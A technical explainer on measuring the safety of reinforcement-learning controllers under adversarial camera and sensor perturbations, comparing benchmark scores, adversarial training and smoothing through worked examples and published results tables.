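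Some recent robustness tests still measure only performance. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests *world models*, controllers that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to choose actions. It perturbs the camera images of four such controllers on 20 simulated tasks. It scores the ten robot-arm tasks by success rate and the other ten, a mix of walking, balancing and reaching, by return.

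If $R(\varepsilon)$ is one of these results at budget ε, the main robustness score is the area under its curve, divided by a fixed constant $C$ and the range of budgets:

$$\text{nAUC}=\frac{1}{C\,(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})}\int_{\varepsilon_{\min}}^{\varepsilon_{\max}}R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Two further scores measure how much lost performance a defence restores and how much of that benefit disappears when the adversary accounts for the defence. Other measures show which parts of an image influence the policy. None of these is a safety cost, although the paper describes its framework as safety-oriented.

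Three versions of the corridor car show what such a score would miss. The first is unaffected by perturbations, the second gradually stalls, and the third has a speedometer that reads too low by the full budget. With $C$ set to the clean return of 420, the scores are:

| | Return at ε = 0 | At 0.1 | At 0.2 | nAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 420 | 420 | 420 | 1.00 |
| Stalls | 420 | 240 | 60 | 0.57 |
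| Speeds | 420 | 450 | 480 | 1.07 |

The speeding car gets the highest robustness score, even though it breaks the speed limit on every step at the largest budget. Success rates also don't measure safety, because a robot arm that knocks over everything around it still succeeds if it then presses the right button.

ARB4WM's choice of attacks may widen this gap. Its five objectives change the policy's actions, make them more random, lower the predicted value of a state, or disturb the controller's internal memory and predictions. None is designed to increase reward or cause a safety violation. Changing the actions resembles the maximal-action-difference attack, and lowering the predicted value resembles the minimum-reward attack, which caused almost no violations in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Reporting a measure of safety violations would help, but a tester who wanted to find unsafe behaviour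 would also need an attack designed to cause it.

The benchmark's results still show how well a controller performs its task when its camera images change, and on balancing tasks a large loss of return may well mean that something fell over. But they can't establish whether a controller stays within safety limits. A tester could check this by setting limits on speeds, positions and contacts in the same simulations.

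### Why one combined score is a poor substitute

Subtracting the weighted cost from the return gives a single number, $J_r-\lambda J_c$, but the ranking of runs then depends on the weight λ. For the car at the start of this section, the clean run scores 420, the stalled run 60 and the speeding run $480-300\lambda$. The speeding run scores highest if λ is below 0.2, falls between the other two if λ is between 0.2 and 1.4, and scores lowest if λ is above 1.4.

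The same calculation on Liu and colleagues' results gives the weight at which the maximum-reward attack would leave the combined score unchanged. At any smaller weight, the attack would improve the score.

| Task | Rise in return | Rise in cost | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 11 | 119 | 0.09 |
| Drone-Run | 13 | 79 | 0.16 |
| Car-Run | 64 | 184 | 0.35 |
| Ant-Circle | 46 | 76 | 0.60 |

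With λ at 0.3, the attack would count as harmful on the first two tasks and helpful on the last two, although it caused many violations on all four. With λ at 1, it would count as harmful on all of them, but the right value of λ also depends on the units of reward. If a designer measured progress in centimetres instead of metres, the rise in return would be 100 times as large, and λ would have to increase by the same factor.

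Liu and colleagues object that combined scores are hard to interpret and require careful tuning, especially when the reward already contains several terms. A combined score can still be useful if there is a defensible way to weigh lost return against safety violations, such as monetary values for a minute's delay and a broken vase, but few benchmark tasks provide one.

The safe-reward score described earlier needs no weight because it sets the return of every violating episode to zero. It would rank the clean car first at 420, the stalled car second at 60 and the speeding car last at zero. But it would also give zero to a car that sped for one step in 300, and a tester who saw only the average score could not tell whether violations or lost performance had lowered the average.

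### Why return is still worth reporting

Even in a safety test, cost alone can't distinguish a policy that works safely from one that does nothing. The stalled car has as low a cost as the car that works. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained to resist attacks had zero cost under every perturbation, but their return was also close to zero because they had failed to learn the task.

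A stalled robot can be dangerous, like a car that stops on a motorway. The designer should then make the cost function penalise speeds below a minimum. Using low return as a substitute would also penalise a car that sensibly slowed down in fog.

Return can also help reveal events that the cost leaves out. In the MetaDrive experiment, a crash ended the episode but added nothing to the cost, so the average cost alone couldn't rule out many early crashes. The return barely changed, which makes many early crashes unlikely if the car earns reward steadily along the road, as it usually does in driving tasks. The crash rate would be better evidence, but not every study reports it.

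A tester can also use the two measures together to get some idea of what to repair. When return and cost rise together, as on Car-Run, the perturbation has probably pushed the policy towards behaviour that the reward encourages, and capping that reward may help. When return falls and cost rises, as on Car-Circle, the robot may have lost control, and a cap would probably do little. The tester would have to look at the recorded runs to confirm either explanation.

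Averages over episodes can suggest a failure that happened in none of them. Suppose a perturbation makes the corridor car stall in half of its episodes, with a return of 60 and no cost, and speed in the other half, with a return of 480 and a cost of 300. The average return is 270 and the average cost is 150, which looks like a car that performs badly and breaks the limit at the same time. A plot of return against cost with one point for each episode would show the two groups.

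## Judging whether a hardened policy is safer

When a policy fails under attack, its designer can train another one to withstand perturbations, which researchers call *hardening*. The two main methods are *adversarial training*, which perturbs the observations while the policy is learning, and *smoothing*, which penalises the policy for changing its action when its observation changes slightly. Either method can improve one score and worsen another, so a tester has to know what the training optimised before interpreting the results.

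### What each method optimises

Liu and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi\circ\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le d\quad\text{for every }\nu$$

Here ν is an adversary that stays within the budget ε, and $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on the observations that ν has altered. Training against every adversary is impossible, so the method uses one, either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack. The policy trains on perturbed observations, and PPO-Lagrangian raises its penalty whenever the cost of those episodes exceeds the limit. The budget starts small and grows, because a strong adversary at the outset could stop the policy from exploring.

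A policy that respects the cost limit under the best possible maximum-cost attack of a given size provably respects it under every perturbation of that size. But a real attack only approximates the best one, so withstanding it doesn't establish this guarantee.

Smoothing adds a penalty to ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\sum_s\ \max_{\|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big]$$

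For each visited state $s$, the training program searches for the nearby observation $\hat s$ that changes the action most, then penalises that change. The maximal-action-difference attack maximises the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues derived the penalty in 2020 from a limit on lost return:

$$\max_s\big\{V(s)-V^{\nu}(s)\big\}\ \le\ 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]r_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat s}D_{\text{TV}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big]$$

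$V$ is the expected discounted return without an attack, $V^\nu$ is the return under the strongest attack, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $D_{\text{TV}}$ is multiplied by 19,802, although the return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if $D_{\text{TV}}$ stays below about 0.005. The bound explains why smoothing might help, but it guarantees little for a real network.

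The methods also differ in whether the penalty on cost adjusts to the violations that an attack would cause. It does in adversarial training, but not in Liu and colleagues' version of smoothing, because that version collects its training episodes without perturbations.

### Steady return and rising cost

Smoothing can make a policy's return steadier without keeping the policy safe. In the earlier corridor example, the car runs for 300 steps with a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. An attack on the speedometer makes the unhardened car drive 0.3 metres per second faster, and smoothing reduces that increase to 0.1. Adversarial training leaves the increase at 0.3 but teaches the car to drive more slowly.

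| Policy | Clean speed | Speed under attack | Return, clean and attacked | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 1.45 | 1.75 | 435, 525 | 300 |
| Smoothed | 1.45 | 1.55 | 435, 465 | 300 |
| Adversarially trained | 1.15 | 1.45 | 345, 435 | 0 |

Smoothing cuts the change in return by two thirds but prevents no violations, because return varies gradually with speed, while any speed over the limit counts as a violation. Only the adversarially trained car is safe, although its return changes as much as the unhardened car's.

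Early tests of both methods measured only return. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, an unhardened Hopper earned 3,168 in clean runs and 734 under the strongest attack, while a smoothed one earned 3,704 and 1,224. Adversarial training did badly. A Hopper that trained under attack for half of its steps earned only 174 in clean runs.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, had more success by training the adversary too. Their method alternates between improving the adversary against a fixed policy and improving the policy against a fixed adversary. An Ant policy trained this way, with smoothing and a network that remembers past observations, earned a return of 3,765 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,511 for smoothing alone. Neither paper measured safety cost, so these results don't show whether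 the policies became safer.

### Car-Circle tested twice

Liu and colleagues measured cost when they compared hardened policies on Car-Circle, using a budget of 0.05 and a cost limit of 5. Each entry gives average return, then average cost, over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

| Policy | Clean | Maximal action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 447 / 1.3 | 181 / 4.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
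| Trained on random noise | 430 / 0.1 | 337 / 103.5 | 289 / 70.9 | 313 / 95.2 |
| Smoothed | 436 / 0.3 | 324 / 17.4 | 295 / 126.3 | 469 / 94.2 |
| Smoothed, maximum-cost variant | 439 / 0.3 | 193 / 0.0 | 311 / 91.1 | 451 / 87.6 |
| Trained on maximum-cost attack | 270 / 0.0 | 319 / 4.4 | 264 / 1.4 | 248 / 9.0 |
| Trained on maximum-reward attack | 275 / 0.0 | 318 / 0.1 | 219 / 2.2 | 281 / 1.7 |

The maximum-cost variant of smoothing penalises a change of action at observations found with the maximum-cost attack instead of the maximal-action-difference attack.

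Ordinary smoothing reduced the loss of return under the maximal-action-difference attack from 266 to 112, as intended, but the safety cost under that attack was higher than without hardening. Under the maximum-reward attack, the smoothed car earned more than in its clean runs while spending nearly a third of its 300 steps out of bounds. As the temptation argument predicts, leaving the permitted area can increase reward. The smoothed car's highest safety cost was 126.3, compared with 89.2 for the unhardened car.

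Adversarial training greatly lowered the car's cost but also reduced its clean return by about 40%. The policy trained on the maximum-cost attack kept its cost at 1.4 under that attack, which would guarantee safety if no attack were stronger. Under the maximum-reward attack its cost was 9.0, above the limit, so the attack used in training evidently did not find the most harmful perturbations. Across Liu and colleagues' six tasks, the policies trained on the maximum-reward attack stayed within the limit under all five attacks on three tasks, while those trained on the maximum-cost attack did so only on Car-Run.

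In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested hardened policies that Liu and colleagues had released. They used their own attack, built from demonstrations, and a budget of 0.10. The table gives mean episode cost:

| Policy | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Trained on maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
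| Trained on maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothed | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothed, maximum-cost variant | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

The ranking on CarCircle has reversed. Adversarial training now reduces the cost by only a third, while a smoothing variant that had a cost of 91.1 in the earlier test has almost none. (Fan and colleagues label this variant "klmc", which appears to be the maximum-cost variant in the earlier table.)

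The larger budget probably explains much of the change for the adversarially trained policies. They had trained with perturbations of up to 0.05 on CarCircle, half the retest budget, and up to 0.025 on the drone tasks, a quarter of it. The adversarially trained corridor car had a safety margin large enough only for the attacks it had trained on. If doubling the budget also doubles the change in its speed, the car goes from 1.15 to 1.75 metres per second and breaks the limit on every step.

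The type of attack is the more likely explanation for the smoothing variant's low cost. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the variant's cost was at most 0.1 under random noise and under both versions of the maximal-action-difference attack. It reached about 90 only when the adversary used the policy's cost or reward critic. Fan and colleagues' attack doesn't use either critic or the policy network. When they gave it access to the network, the cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5, still far below the earlier 91.1. A poor fit is an unlikely reason for the low cost, because they fitted the attacker's models separately to each policy, and those models were about as accurate as the ones for the unhardened policies.

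Chance may also have played a part. Fan and colleagues tested one trained network for each combination of task and hardening method, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness. Running both attacks on the same networks at both budgets would separate the explanations. Without that test, the results support only the conclusions that adversarial training helped greatly at the budget used in training and that the smoothing variant resisted attackers who lacked the critics.

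The drone results need similar caution. On DroneRun, the cost under attack was 65.6 for the unhardened policy and 210.3 after training on the maximum-reward attack. The lower figure doesn't show that the unhardened policy was safer, because the attack happened to work badly on it. Fan and colleagues' attack, which had access to that policy's network, had caused a cost of 267.1 at the same budget. On DroneCircle, both policies had a cost of 43.2, but this doesn't establish equal safety because crashes cut episodes short and limited the unhardened policy's cost.

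A hardened policy can also look safe because the tester's attacks are too weak. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate adversary against each smoothed policy, rewarding it for reducing the policy's return. On Walker2d, the smoothed policy's return stayed at or above 3,668 under five earlier attacks but fell to 2,908 under the trained adversary. A tester should therefore search for a new attack on each hardened policy instead of replaying the perturbations that defeated the unhardened one.

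### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

On Ant-Circle, the maximum-cost variant of smoothing had zero cost under every attack, but its return without an attack was 0.65, compared with 187 for the unhardened policy.

Liu and colleagues explain how the smoothing penalty can stop a policy from learning its task. When the maximum-reward attack alters the observations, the penalty pushes the policy to replace its high-reward responses with the lower-reward actions it takes on unaltered observations. This makes it less likely to discover better behaviour. Training with the maximum-cost attack can fail in the same way when unsafe actions also earn high rewards.

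To keep such policies from winning the safety comparison, Liu and colleagues excluded any whose clean return was below 30% of the unhardened policy's. Their results cover six hardening methods on six tasks, or 36 combinations, 12 of which used adversarial training against a maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack. Other cut-offs would have had these effects:

| Minimum share of unhardened return | Combinations excluded, of 36 | Adversarially trained ones excluded, of 12 |
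|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 70% | 15 | 7 |

Any cut-off from 17% to 43% would have excluded the same four, so the exact choice of 30% was not critical. But a stricter cut-off could change the conclusion. At 70%, both adversarially trained policies on Car-Circle would be excluded, and every remaining policy would have a cost of at least 38 under the maximum-cost attack. A reader would conclude that hardening had failed on that task, when it had made the cars slower but much safer.

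No single percentage works as the minimum acceptable performance for every task. A delivery robot may still be useful at half speed, but a drone cannot stay in the air with half the lift it needs. Where possible, the tester should base that minimum on what the task requires and set it before looking at the safety results.

### Safety bought with lower return

Even an active policy may be safe because it is cautious. Fan and colleagues tested CarRun policies they had trained with FOCOPS, a safe-learning method without hardening. These cars drove more slowly, with clean returns of 721 to 794 compared with 853 for the standard policy. At budgets up to 0.10, they had zero cost, even when the attacker could use their networks. At a budget of 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, while the standard policy's was 257.

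Driving slower keeps the car further below the speed limit, but a better attack can still push it over. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Car-Run, unhardened FOCOPS policies also earned less reward than the standard ones, and the maximum-cost attack raised their cost to 27 at a budget of only 0.05. That was much lower than the standard policies' 184 but still above the cost limit.

If caution alone provides so much protection, does adversarial training add anything? A fair test compares policies with similar clean returns, and Liu and colleagues' FOCOPS results on Car-Circle happen to allow this:

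| FOCOPS policy | Clean return | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 304 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| Trained on maximum-reward attack | 306 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Here, adversarial training made the cars much safer without visibly lowering their return. This is good evidence that it can do more than slow a policy down, at least on one task and at the budget used in training.

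Smoothing can also lower clean return. Fan and colleagues report this loss alongside the fall in attack cost, and give the example of a smoothed DroneRun policy that earned 553, compared with 1,137 without hardening. At 49% of the unhardened return, this policy would pass the 30% rule but fail a 50% one. The size of the loss depends partly on how heavily the designer weights the penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 Hopper experiments, clean return was 3,705 for the main smoothed policy but 1,436 for the most heavily smoothed one.

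A lower return may be worth accepting when a violation could injure someone. But the tester should report the drop in return and compare the hardened policy with a simpler alternative, such as an unhardened policy trained with a stricter speed limit.

### Reading a results table

Liu and colleagues' results on Ant-Circle show how these checks work together. The budget was 0.025, the cost limit was 5, and episodes lasted up to 300 steps. All the columns after clean return give average cost.

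| Policy | Clean return | Clean | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 187 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |
| Smoothed | 198 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 76.5 | 82.2 |
| Smoothed, maximum-cost variant | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on maximum-cost attack | 122 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| Trained on maximum-reward attack | 123 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

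The clean return rules out the inactive policy. The other policies all stay within the limit in the clean, random-noise and maximal-action-difference columns, so those columns can't show which are safe under attack. A paper that reported only those columns could have called the unhardened Ant policy robust.

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward columns distinguish the policies. Since an attacker can choose either attack, the relevant figure is the higher of the two, which is 80.6 without hardening, 82.2 with smoothing, and 9.0 and 5.7 with adversarial training. Comparing these rows is fair because the policies use the same base learning method, budget and number of training runs. It would not be fair to compare the 9.0 with Fan and colleagues' costs at a budget of 0.10, or one policy's cost under random noise with another's under a directed attack.

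The table doesn't include a termination rate, so the low costs could come from Ants that fell over early. That is unlikely, because both adversarially trained policies earned returns between 108 and 129 under every attack, close to their clean returns.

The cost of 5.7 could be above the limit of 5 by chance. Its standard deviation is 10.1, so its standard error would be about 0.6 even if all 250 episodes were independent. The cost of 9.0 is more clearly above the limit, although five training runs is a small sample.

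Adversarial training made the Ant much safer against these attacks, cutting the worst measured cost by about 90%, but it also reduced clean return by a third. The policy trained on the maximum-cost attack still exceeds the limit of 5, and the one trained on the maximum-reward attack is too close to the limit to judge. Ordinary smoothing gave no protection against the attacks that used critics, but the smoothed policy is the better choice for an operator who expects only small random sensor errors. It has the highest return in the table and a cost of 2.8 under noise.
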